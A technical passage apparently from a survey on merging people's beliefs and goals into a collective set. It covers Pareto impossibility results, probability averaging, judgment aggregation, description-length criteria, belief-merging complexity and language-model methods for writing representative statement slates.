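Choices that affect only one person show the mechanism most clearly. Suppose A can have either a certain benefit worth 0.8 to him or a gamble worth 1 to him if the event happens and nothing otherwise. He prefers the gamble because he gives the event a probability of 0.9. Nobody else cares, so the group must accept the gamble. If A's utility has any weight, the group's probability for the event must then be at least 0.8. B is offered the same kind of choice, but with a certain benefit worth 0.2, and takes the certain benefit. Nobody else cares about this choice either, so if B's utility has any weight, the group's probability can be at most 0.2. The group can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of them no weight.

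### What the repairs cost

Since unanimity can be spurious, most proposed fixes weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply it only to options whose results depend on events that all members give the same probability. The group then no longer has to endorse the bet between A and B. They prove that under this restriction the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

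The drawback, as Metschl points out, is that the group may ignore a unanimous choice whenever beliefs differ, and members may insist on that choice even after they learn why the others agree with them. He discusses an alternative by Isaac Levi under which the group ignores fewer of these choices. Each member keeps his own utilities but reevaluates the options using everyone else's probabilities, and the group has to respect a shared preference only if every member still holds it under each set of probabilities. The preference for the bet fails this test, because with B's probabilities A would expect to lose 0.9. Members may reasonably ask why they should test their preferences against beliefs they consider false.

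Restricting the principle to shared probabilities does not remove every spurious agreement either. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives the example of people who all think it highly probable that Brexit harms the British economy, but for contradictory reasons. Some believe that government advisers said it would and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong.

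Dietrich's main objection to averaging probabilities is that it makes the group learn inconsistently. He adapts a story by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen are about to fight a duel. The first may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon. The pair can either update the probabilities it had already combined, or let each man update his own and combine the results. The table gives the pair's probability that the first man would win:

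| How the pair combines probabilities | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Geometric average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the ordinary average, whether the men fight depends on the order. Given their average utilities, the duel is worth about 0.08 at a probability of 0.83 and −0.19 at 0.72, while staying at home is worth 0. Someone who controls when the news arrives could therefore control the decision.

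To take the geometric average, the two men multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. They get the same answer whether they average before or after learning the news, because the news rules out one possibility without changing how likely each man thinks the remaining ones are relative to one another.

Dietrich proved that, under four conditions, a group must add up its members' utilities and take a weighted geometric average of their probabilities, though the choice of weights is left open. The group must rank options by expected utility, respond to public information as an individual would, and change its preferences continuously with its members'. It must also satisfy the Pareto principle, but only when the members agree on every probability. The theorem does not hold when there are only two possibilities, because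 any news then either changes nothing or settles the question.

Geometric averages also have drawbacks. If one member with any weight gives a possibility a probability of zero, so does the group, however likely everyone else thinks it is. The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose A gives an event a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, so the group gives it 0.5. They then split "the event does not happen" into two cases. A gives each case 0.1, while B gives them 0.79 and 0.01. The group's probability for the event rises to 0.56, whereas an ordinary average would stay at 0.5. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also tend to change when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so ordinary averages are not stable in practice either.

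In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives ordinary averages from other axioms. The most important applies when someone joins a group that is indifferent between two options. If the newcomer's beliefs differ from the group's only in ways that do not affect those options, the newcomer's preference must break the tie. Another axiom requires that the group's ranking not depend on redundant options, where an option is redundant if every member is indifferent between it and some other option. Together with four milder conditions, including equal treatment of members, these axioms force the group to average its members' probabilities and add up their utilities, after scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

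Without equal treatment, each member can have one fixed weight for beliefs and another for utilities. The owners could then give their engineer extra weight for her beliefs alone. The drawback is the inconsistent learning that Dietrich describes. An ordinary average is easier to explain and may be good enough for a single decision, but a group that will keep receiving new information has good reason to prefer a geometric average.

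### Members who are unsure of the probabilities

Asking people for exact probabilities may exaggerate their disagreement. A member could instead hold a set of plausible probabilities and consider one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that if each member again has a pair of outcomes that only he cares about, the full Pareto principle requires every probability the group considers plausible to be plausible to every member whose utility has weight. If A considers anything from 0.6 to 0.9 plausible and B anything from 0.1 to 0.7, the group can give both of them weight and hold any range within 0.6 to 0.7. If B's range stops at 0.5, the group must give one of them zero weight.

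Overlapping ranges therefore seem to offer a way out, but the escape is fragile. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility vary by degrees. Each member assigns every probability distribution p a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and higher for less plausible ones. The member considers option f at least as good as option g if

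(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p)

for every p. An implausible distribution has a large c(p), so it rarely stands in the way of a preference. Nakamura proved that, under the Pareto principle and the same condition about outcomes, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its own c₀ satisfies

c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

for every distribution p and every member i, where aᵢ is that member's weight. The group must consider at least one distribution most plausible, so c₀ has to be 0 somewhere. At that point cᵢ must also be 0 for every member with a positive weight. The group can therefore give everyone weight only if they all share a most plausible distribution.

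Suppose A finds 0.50 the single most plausible probability, B finds 0.51 the most plausible, and each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. The group must still give one of them no weight. Such members may have incomplete or intransitive preferences, and the proof assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit. But the result makes it unlikely that vagueness alone will make the Pareto principle workable in a real group, where people seldom have exactly the same best guess.

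Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study the rule that if no member considers x at least as good as y, the group must not either. This rule protected undecided members when everyone agreed on the probabilities. But they found that when beliefs are sets of probabilities, it can produce spurious unanimity even among people who hold the same set.

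In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and these values are swapped in the other. Both think the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the rule, the group must not either. But the reform's values to Ann and Bob add up to −40 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally has to prefer the status quo at every probability.

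Kurata and Nakamura proved that the rule leaves only two possibilities, again provided that each member has a pair of outcomes that only he cares about. Either every member with a positive weight holds the same single probability distribution, which the group's set must include, or only one member has a positive weight and the group's set includes all of his distributions. So if the members share a set of more than one distribution, the group must adopt one member's tastes.

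They then limit the rule to options on which the members' tastes do not conflict. This removes the impossibility and yields a new requirement for combining beliefs. For every choice of one plausible distribution from each member, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the chosen distributions. Suppose Ann finds probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible and Bob finds 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues would have allowed the group to adopt 0.8 alone, although Bob considers it far too high. The new rule excludes this because the group's set must also include a probability between Bob's highest figure, 0.3, and Ann's lowest, 0.6. If the group also respects agreement in the usual way on options where tastes do not conflict, and all members have the same set of probabilities, the group adopts exactly that set.

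### When a group's reasons contradict its members' verdict

Even people with identical goals can face this problem. In the earlier example of three workers and a safety guard, a majority accepts each reason for buying the guard, but all three oppose the purchase. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) asks whether a better rule for judging the reasons would prevent such results.

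If the decision requires every reason to hold, a high enough majority threshold for each one is enough. Other decisions are harder. Suppose three owners will approve a project if it meets at least two of four criteria: cheap, quiet, popular and safe. The first thinks it is cheap and quiet, the second cheap and popular, and the third cheap and safe. All three would approve it, but only "cheap" has a majority, so the group rejects the project if it votes on the criteria. Letting one vote out of three establish a criterion creates the opposite problem. If one owner thinks the project is only cheap, another only quiet and the third only popular, all three would reject it, but the group finds that it meets three criteria and approves it.

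Nehring proved that this difficulty is general. He assumes that any combination of answers to the criteria is possible, that the group settles each criterion using only the members' answers to it, and that more support never counts against a criterion or the decision. If the decision depends on at least five criteria and none of them is necessary or sufficient on its own, every rule except a dictatorship will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict. For decisions that require a minimum number of criteria to be met, more than one but fewer than all, this result requires only four criteria.

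The problem remains when beliefs are expressed as probabilities. Suppose two partners have the same goals and disagree only about the facts. They can make an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, below the 10% needed to break even. But if they first average their probabilities for each event, they get 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 25% chance of success and a clear reason to invest.

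A group can avoid the conflict by judging its answers as a whole. Nehring describes a rule that picks the consistent set of answers whose least supported answer has as much support as possible. It never overturns a unanimous view, but a change of mind on one question can alter the group's answer to another. In his example, seven judges accept by five to two that a defendant had a duty of care, and by four to three that he was negligent, but only two judges accept both. The rule overturns the narrower majority, so the group finds no negligence. If two judges then decide there was no duty, the group finds that he was negligent, although no judge has changed their view on negligence.

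Nehring thinks that whether a unanimous verdict should prevail depends on whose interests are at stake. Partners investing their own money have a strong claim to refuse an investment that both consider bad. If they are trustees for a child, their preferences don't matter in themselves, and the group may do better to judge each event separately and follow the result. This leads to the odd conclusion that two trustees should make an investment that either of them, acting alone, should turn down. Nehring accepts this conclusion because he thinks a group can have beliefs of its own. Those who find that hard to accept can still agree that the trustees' verdict is only evidence about what is good for the child.

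Levi's test distinguishes the partners' refusal from the bet between A and B. If either partner adopts all of the other's probabilities, the chance of success is still 9%, so the partners would still refuse. A and B want to bet only as long as each keeps his own beliefs.

### Merging beliefs first and goals second

The 100 owners can avoid wishful thinking by settling the facts before they compare what they want. They would first decide by majority vote, or by a soil test if they have one, whether the ground is soft, and treat the answer as a constraint. A vote of 60 to 40 for soft ground would then rule out the pool, however many people want it. Next they would combine what each of them wants on soft ground, using whatever balance between the total and the worst-served member they consider fair. Separating the steps also lets them weight members differently in each, so that the engineer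 counts for more only on the facts.

This approach requires members to separate what they believe from what they want, and the group cannot tell the two apart from members' choices alone. An owner who votes for the pool may be sure that the ground is firm or may just want a pool very much. Dietrich notes that economists can infer beliefs from choices only by assuming that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world, an assumption they cannot test. So the group has to ask about beliefs directly, and an owner who wants the pool has a reason to say that the ground is firm. Relying on measurements where they exist would reduce the effect of such misreporting.

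Settling the facts first can also lead to a plan that every member rejects. When the matter affects only the members, Levi's test is a sensible check. If they would all still reject the plan after adopting one another's beliefs, the group should drop it. If some would then accept it, they have found a factual disagreement worth investigating before they act.

Goertzel joined goals to beliefs because a goal may make no sense without the belief behind it. That is a good reason to record goals and beliefs together, but not to merge them in one step. If the group records what each owner would want under either answer about the ground, it can change a belief and still know which goal goes with it.

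## Keeping the collective set short

A group that records what its members would want under every combination of answers to factual questions can end up with a very long document. Each yes/no question doubles the number of cases, so ten questions produce 1,024. A short set is easier for members to read before they agree to it, and easier to check for contradictions. It is also easier to apply to new cases, because a statement like "keep the rent affordable" covers situations that a list of past decisions would miss.

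Sampling is another reason to keep the set short. Suppose an estate has 5,000 residents and the compiler interviews 100. A long enough charter can match every quirk of those 100, including the worries of three whose cellars happened to flood last week. Another 100 residents would have different quirks, so the detailed charter may fit the whole estate worse than a shorter one. This reason doesn't apply when the compiler has everyone's views, as with the four co-owners.

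When a group shortens its set, it may lose useful exceptions as well as rare wishes. A ban on dogs, for example, may lose its exception for guide dogs. The set may also stop giving guidance. Nearly everyone accepts "be considerate", but it does not settle whether someone may practise the drums at nine in the evening. To notice this kind of loss, a group has to look at the worst outcome its set permits as well as the best.

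### What to count

Counting statements is the simplest measure, but anyone can lower the count by joining two statements with "and". Counting words or symbols avoids this, but the same content can be worded in many ways. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, therefore count only the length of the shortest formula with a given meaning. "Today is Monday" means the same as "today is Monday, and it is either raining or not", so they ignore the second's extra length.

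The shortest version also depends on what the reader already knows. Under leximax, the rule that protects the worst-served member first, the co-owners' answer was no pool, no rent increase, and exactly one of the court and the car park. They might drop the last part because it is the most complicated, but the two remaining statements also permit building nothing. Building nothing would leave members 1 and 2 at distance 3, whereas no member was further than 2 from the original answer.

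They could drop "no pool" instead and lose nothing. Under the chairman's rule, keeping the present rent means building at most one project, so a court or a car park already excludes the pool. The table compares three ways of getting down to two statements:

| Short version | Outcomes it permits | Largest distance to any member |
|---|---|---|
| No pool; no rent increase | 0000, 0010, 0100 | 3 |
| A court or a car park; no rent increase | 0010, 0100 | 2 |
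| A car park; no rent increase | 0010 | 2 |

The second version means the same as the full answer. The third is just as close to the worst-served member, but it settles a tie that the owners may have wanted to discuss. A group should look for redundant statements before it gives up any content. But the shortest text is not always the easiest to use, because a reader who forgets the chairman's rule might think the second version allows a pool.

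### Description length

*Minimum description length* is a principle from statistics that measures shortness and closeness in the same unit. It chooses the set that minimises

(length of the set) + (length of the corrections needed to recover each member's views from it)

Both lengths are in bits, where one bit records one yes/no choice. Suppose an exception for wheelchair users takes 60 bits to state. Without it, the compiler must add an 8-bit correction for each member who wants it. Corrections for seven members take 56 bits and corrections for eight take 64, so the exception belongs in the set once eight members want it.

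On these figures, the threshold is eight whether the group has a hundred members or a million, so a small minority does better than it would under Goertzel's average similarity. But description length also doesn't account for how much the exception matters to those who want it.

*Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text, is an attempt to make length depend less on the chosen language. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, since one can add an interpreter that translates one language into the other. The interpreter hardly matters for a very long text, but it may be longer than a charter of twenty statements, so the choice of language can still determine which of two drafts counts as shorter. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so a group would have to use an approximation,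 such as the size of a compressed file.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel notes that different goal-and-belief sets may come with different measures of simplicity. A minority religious community may have one word for a practice that outsiders need a paragraph to describe. If the group measures length in the majority's vocabulary, that community's goals will look complicated and are more likely to be left out of the collective set.

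### How long a merged set can become

Combining short sets can produce a long one. The main results on this problem are about *belief revision*, in which one agent must accept new information that contradicts its beliefs. Revision is the special case of merging in which the group has one member and the new information is the constraint, so a merging rule cannot guarantee shorter results than the revision rule it becomes in that case.

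Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (1995), in *Size of a revised knowledge base*, looked for the smallest formula equivalent to the revised beliefs. For some revision rules, this formula's length is at most polynomial in the combined length of the original beliefs and the new information, but for others there is no polynomial bound if a standard assumption about computational complexity holds.

*How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* (Nebel, 1996) surveys which rules keep the set short and which do not. Rules that only keep or delete whole statements keep it short, because the result contains only old statements and the new information. For example, the rule known as "when in doubt, throw it out" keeps an old statement only if it appears in every consistent selection of old statements to which no other can be added without contradiction.

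A less drastic rule accepts whatever follows from every one of these selections, of which there can be very many. If an agent believes both statements in each of 20 pairs and then learns that exactly one in each pair is true, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, selections. The result is still short here, because the selections have only the new information in common. But Cadoli and colleagues proved that the length of the result has no polynomial bound in general, unless NP is contained in coNP/poly.

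Revision by Hamming distance, which Nebel calls Dalal's scheme, is more relevant to the co-owners because adding the distances and leximax both reduce to it when there is only one member. The result can always be written as a formula of polynomial length if new terms are allowed. These terms can, for instance, stand for the agent's old answers and count how many have changed. If the formula may use only the original vocabulary, there is no polynomial bound on its length unless NP is contained in P/poly. A group can therefore shorten its set by defining new terms, as contracts do, but readers have to learn the definitions.

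NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a way to make a set of statements true together. P/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly with a cheat sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. For each size, the proofs construct a single revision whose result contains the answers to all the hard questions of that size. If the result always had a short formula, that formula would serve as the cheat sheet.

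The *polynomial hierarchy* is a sequence of classes of problems built on top of NP, each containing the one before. If NP were in P/poly, all levels from the second up would be the same, and if it were in coNP/poly, all levels from the third up would be the same. Cadoli and colleagues report that most researchers in the field consider such a collapse very unlikely.

These are worst-case results about how length grows, so a typical group won't necessarily end up with an enormous charter. Nebel also reports that for Dalal's scheme and others that compare whole outcomes, the result stays short, even in the original vocabulary, if the new information has a limited size. In merging, new information of limited size corresponds to a short constraint like the chairman's rule, at least for a group of one.

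A group could also store the information needed to work out the result instead of writing out the result itself. Liberatore and Schaerf study this for updates, which adjust beliefs to a change in the world. Depending on the update rule, storing the old beliefs together with the update can take far less space than writing out the updated beliefs. The co-owners would keep everyone's wishes, the chairman's rule and the merging method on file. This would save space, but they would have to run a calculation to find out what they had decided.

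### Merging in a simpler language

A group can limit the kinds of statement it allows instead of the length of the set. The best-known restriction is to *Horn clauses*, which include facts ("build a court"), bans ("do not build both a pool and a court") and rules with one conclusion ("a pool and a court together raise the rent"). Computers can quickly work out what follows from them, and people often find such rules easy to read. But Horn clauses cannot express a choice such as "a court or a car park".

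This language can express every co-owner's wishes and the chairman's rule, but not the leximax answer. The smallest example in *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (Creignou, Papini and colleagues, 2016) has the same structure. One member wants a, another wants b, and the constraint forbids both. The usual operators return "exactly one of a and b", which no set of Horn clauses can express.

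Creignou and colleagues study ways of adjusting an operator's result until it fits the language. They require that the adjusted result be consistent whenever the original is, keep every consequence that the language can express, and leave the original alone if it already fits. It must also not depend on how members word their sets. They examine three methods:

- **Adding outcomes.** If a set of Horn clauses permits two outcomes, it must also permit the outcome that accepts only what both accept. A court alone and a car park alone have no building in common, so the method adds building nothing. This gives the co-owners the first version in the table, "no pool; no rent increase".
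- **Picking one outcome.** The method takes whichever of the best outcomes comes first in an order fixed in advance. If the car park comes before the court, it gives the third version.
- **A mixture.** The method picks one outcome if none of the best outcomes fully satisfies any member, and adds outcomes otherwise.

All three keep the four most basic merging postulates, IC0 to IC3. The next table shows what happens to the other five when the original operator uses Hamming distance:

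| Method | Equal treatment of two members (IC4) | IC5 and IC7 | IC6 and IC8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding outcomes, after summing distances | kept | lost | lost |
| Adding outcomes, after leximax | lost | lost | lost |
| Picking one outcome | lost | kept | lost |
| Mixture | kept | lost | lost |

Adding outcomes can treat members unequally. If one member wants neither of two things and another wants both, leximax recommends exactly one, which is fair to both members. Adding outcomes then also permits having neither, which makes the first member's ideal acceptable but not the second's. Something similar happens with the co-owners, because building nothing at the present rent is exactly what member 3 asked for.

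IC5 and IC6 concern agreement between subgroups, and IC7 and IC8 concern stability when options disappear. If the council rules out the car park, the owners' adjusted answer still permits a court or nothing. But if they merge their views again under the tighter constraint, leximax selects only the court, which already fits the language. This violates IC7, because building nothing was acceptable before the council's decision but not after it.

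Creignou and colleagues prove that every adjustment meeting their requirements, not just these three methods, loses both IC6 and IC8 if it starts from summed distances or leximax and the distance depends only on how many items differ. The same holds for *Krom* clauses, which may mention at most two items each. Krom clauses can express "a court or a car park" but not the chairman's rule, each part of which mentions three items. If the language can't express the constraint, adding outcomes can produce a result that breaks the constraint.

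Creignou and colleagues mention an operator for Horn clauses that avoids these losses, satisfying all the postulates by using a different kind of distance. A group that wants a simple language may therefore do better to choose a distance suited to that language from the start than to repair the result afterwards.

Requiring simple statements can also make a set longer. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* proves that no translation from ordinary propositional logic into Horn clauses can both preserve all consequences and always keep the length polynomial, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A group that wants a short set may therefore have to choose a different draft from one that wants simple sentences.

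### Short slates of statements

Another approach is to fix the length in advance and count how many members the text represents well. It does not require a single consistent set. If the four co-owners may publish two statements, each representing two people, they can choose "build all three and accept the higher rent" for members 1 and 2, and "build only a car park at the present rent" for members 3 and 4. The members' distances from their own statements are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. No single outcome could be as close to the members, but the owners cannot carry out both statements.

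In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for writing such a *slate* of k statements for n people. It uses a language model to predict how highly a person would rate a statement and to write a statement that a large enough part of a group would rate highly. The method looks for the statement whose n/k strongest supporters rate it as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets those supporters aside, and repeats with everyone else.

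If the model does both tasks perfectly, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents an equal share of the members, and that no group of at least n/k people all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level while rating their own assigned statements below that level.

To see why this works, suppose such a group existed. Just before the method first set aside a member of the group, the whole group was still waiting, so a statement that satisfied all of them was available. The method chose a statement that did at least as well for its n/k supporters, so the member it set aside cannot have a complaint.

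The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those that participants submitted. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if it can process the opinions of at most an eighth of the members at a time, the number of requests needed can grow exponentially with the size of the group. Their proof relies on contrived opinions, with a separate popular statement for almost any subgroup. If opinions have more structure, for example if people differ along only a few dimensions, random samples are enough. The necessary sample size rises steeply with the number of statements but does not depend on population size.

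For a later version of the paper, they tested the method in August 2024 on opinions about abortion. They surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4o to write five statements. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well they captured their views. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that maximised the average rating:

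| | Slate from the method | Slate from a single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a complaint, judged against the other slate | 5 people | 9 people |

A group needed 20 people to violate the guarantee, so neither slate failed this limited test. The ratings are impressive for five statements on such a divisive subject, although choosing the assignment after seeing the ratings makes both slates look better. The advantage over a single request is small, and most of the benefit may come from allowing several statements, since the average rating across all ten statements and all participants was only 2.74.

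*The Deliberative Deficit* questions whether language models can predict people's opinions of new statements well enough, especially on contested topics. When Fish and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it put pairs with different true ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. But it was given each person's written answers and their ratings of four other statements, so a group with only a short comment from each member should expect worse predictions.

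*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each group can claim words in proportion to its size. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority gets nine tenths of the text. A word limit helps smaller minorities. A group of 12% has no guaranteed claim to one of five statements, but it can claim about 19 of 160 words.

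They also show that if the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels, members may end up 2β levels worse off than guaranteed, and that no method can do better in the worst case. An error of one level could therefore leave someone two levels worse off, which is a lot on a scale with six or seven. If the statements the model writes win only 80% of the support that the best one would, a group must be 1.25 times as large to have a guaranteed claim. The formal guarantee is weak with errors of the size Fish and colleagues found, so the case for using these methods rests mainly on how well they perform in trials.

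Boehmer and colleagues tried their version on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They limited each slate of statements to 160 words for the reviews, or two per person, and 164 words for the suggestions, or four per person. The slates' average ratings were between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four other methods. One of those methods wrote five statements of any length. Its slates were two to three times as long as the others but still scored lower, because five statements did not cover the whole range of opinions. The number of words is therefore probably a better measure of compactness here than the number of statements.

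These ratings came from GPT-4o, which had also helped to write the slates. The evaluation used a different prompt, and its ratings correlated only weakly with those used to build the slates. The weak correlation makes the comparison more independent, but it also casts doubt on whether either set of ratings reflects what the people would have said.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, present a method for populations of millions. An AI system keeps simulations of perhaps a thousand randomly sampled people and consults about ten of the simulations for each question. In the simplest version of the method, each person in the sample starts with one unit of money, and a response costs n/k units. The method gradually lowers the rating a person must give a response to count as a supporter, and adds a response to the slate as soon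 as its supporters can afford it. A group large enough to pay for three responses can therefore get three, at a rating level that depends on how much its members agree.

Kraiczy and colleagues proved that if everyone's ratings share a certain mathematical structure, a sample that grows only with the logarithm of the population is large enough for the guarantee to hold approximately. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their method satisfied the guarantee more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. The tests measured how well the chosen responses represented the simulated people, so they don't show how well the simulations represented real people.

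A group that has to act still needs to turn its slate into one set, a step Kraiczy and colleagues leave to future work. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to write a single statement directly, choosing each word or part of a word through a group decision that takes everyone's welfare into account. The group could instead merge the statements in its slate as if they were a small profile, weighting them equally because each represents the same number of people. Merging five statements is much easier than merging a hundred people's views, but the result would lack anything the slate left out.

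## Computing the set and checking it for unfairness and manipulation

With four yes/no items, the co-owners had 16 combinations to compare, few enough to list by hand. Each further item doubles the number of combinations. Twenty items give about a million, and 60 give about 10¹⁸, which would take a computer more than 36 years to check at a billion per second. A group with a longer list therefore needs a method that finds the best combination without checking them all. It also needs ways to test the result, since nobody can read through all the alternatives.

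### How hard the main rules are

Voting on each item with a fixed threshold is easy to compute, and so is deciding the premises first. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) classes both as polynomial, which means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Rules that compare whole sets are harder. To classify them, theorists imagine an *oracle* that instantly answers any question in NP, where solutions are quick to check. Three classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

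- **Θ₂ᵖ**: a computer can solve the problem quickly if it may ask the oracle a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.
- **Δ₂ᵖ**: the same, but the number of questions may grow polynomially.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: a computer with the oracle's help can quickly check a proposed solution, but may have no quick way to find one.

Konieczny and colleagues show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose 100 owners have views on 60 items, so the total Hamming distance is between 0 and 6,000. One question to the oracle settles whether any allowed combination has a total of 3,000 or less. Each answer halves the range, so 13 questions find the smallest total. One more question settles whether any combination with that total leaves out, say, the pool. Leximax compares lists of distances instead of totals. If the computer writes each list as a single number, there are up to 61¹⁰⁰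 possible values, and halving the range takes about 600 questions. Adding Hamming distances is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class, and leximax is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

Some difficulty is unavoidable. Konieczny and colleagues consider any rule that always gives a consistent result and returns exactly what the members jointly hold when nothing conflicts. Suppose F and G are unrelated statements, and one member believes "F or x" while the other believes "F or not x". Together, these beliefs amount to F, so the rule has to return F if F can be true, and something else that is consistent if it cannot. The result therefore implies "F and not G" exactly when F can be true and G cannot. This means that working out what the result implies is at least as hard as deciding whether F can be true and G cannot, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

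### What solvers can handle

These are worst cases, and programs often do much better on real data. A SAT solver looks for a way of marking statements true or false that meets a list of conditions. A MaxSAT solver also accepts conditions that it may break, each with a weight, and it keeps the total weight of the broken conditions as low as possible. For the co-owners, the solver could not break the chairman's rule, and overruling the majority on an item would add that item's net vote to the total. The solution with the lowest total is 1111, as before.

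Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, used such solvers on 405 sets of real rankings in which no option beat all the others. They allowed 30 minutes for each. The table covers eight of their nine rules:

| Rule (their name for it) | Class | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total Hamming distance (Kemeny) | Θ₂ᵖ | 95.1% |
| Follow as many majorities as possible (Slater) | Θ₂ᵖ | 93.3% |
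| Smallest largest distance (MaxHamming) | Θ₂ᵖ | 15.5% |
| Leave out as few members as possible (Young) | Θ₂ᵖ | 99.8% |
| Change as few answers as possible (Dodgson) | Θ₂ᵖ | 83.5% |
| Follow as many of the largest majorities as possible, then of the next largest (LexiMax) | Δ₂ᵖ | 91.9% |
| Accept items in order of support (Ranked agenda) | Σ₂ᵖ | 96.3% |
| Accept items in any order (Condorcet) | Σ₂ᵖ | 60.2% |

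The figures are not fully comparable, because under some rules, such as Young and Dodgson, the result only had to contain a winner instead of a complete ranking. Even so, the class of a rule is clearly a poor guide to how long it takes. The median rule (Kemeny) and the rule that minimises the largest distance are in the same class, but the solver finished nearly all the cases for one and fewer than a sixth for the other. This is discouraging for groups that want to protect their worst-served member. Any leximax result also has the smallest possible largest distance, so leximax on members' distances is unlikely to be faster. (The LexiMax in the table sorts majorities, not members.)

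The number of members hardly matters for the median rule, because the solver needs only the net votes. On random rankings by 1,000 voters, the better of two solvers could handle up to 80 options (3,160 yes/no comparisons). An earlier program by other researchers managed 15 options (105 comparisons). Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo later added integer programming in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, and again outperformed the earlier program by a wide margin under all nine rules. A charter with a few hundred statements therefore looks feasible under the median rule, although its constraints may be less regular than those of a ranking. If the computation proves too slow, the group could state its constraints in a simpler language, an approach that *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) explores.

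### Repairing one statement at a time

Starting from an inconsistent draft and fixing its contradictions one at a time takes less computation. Goertzel warns against this in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* without giving data, but a small example shows how the method can miss a consistent set close to the draft.

Suppose a draft plan for the block makes seven statements: build a pool, build a court, keep the present rent, keep the lawn, keep the garden quiet, hire no caretaker and buy no extra insurance. Either building alone would make each of the last five wishes impossible, so the draft breaks five rules. Dropping only the pool fixes none of them, because the court still conflicts with all five wishes, and dropping only the court fails for the same reason. Giving up one of the wishes, such as the lawn, fixes one broken rule. A method that makes a change only if it leaves fewer broken rules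 will therefore give up the five wishes one by one and end at distance 5 from the draft.

Dropping both buildings takes only two changes. A global search finds this solution. Of the 128 combinations, 35 are consistent, and the nearest of these is at distance 2. The step-by-step method misses it because the first change alone brings no improvement. Changing two statements at a time would help here, but the method would fail again if the draft contained a third building with the same effects.

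The example shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does. Step-by-step repair is still useful for getting a first answer quickly. The group can then use a solver to check whether any consistent set is closer, and stop if there is none.

### Does the result keep what everyone accepts?

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Disjunctive Merging*, distinguish two meanings of unanimity. The first concerns outcomes. If the constraint allows an outcome that satisfies every member, that outcome must be among the results. Every operator that meets the standard merging postulates satisfies this condition. The second concerns statements, or formulas. If a statement follows from every member's set, it must also follow from the result. This condition applies only if the constraint allows at least one member to get everything they want.

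To run the second test, the co-owners list every combination that fully satisfies at least one of them: 1111, 1110, 0110 and 0000. All four include either both the court and the car park or neither, so every owner's set implies "a court if and only if a car park". The leximax answer, which includes exactly one of the two, violates this statement. The compromise 0111 satisfies it but violates another shared statement, "no rent increase without a pool". Only disjunctive operators, which here select 1111 and 0000, always pass the test, because every member accepts the statement that the outcome must be one that fully satisfies somebody.

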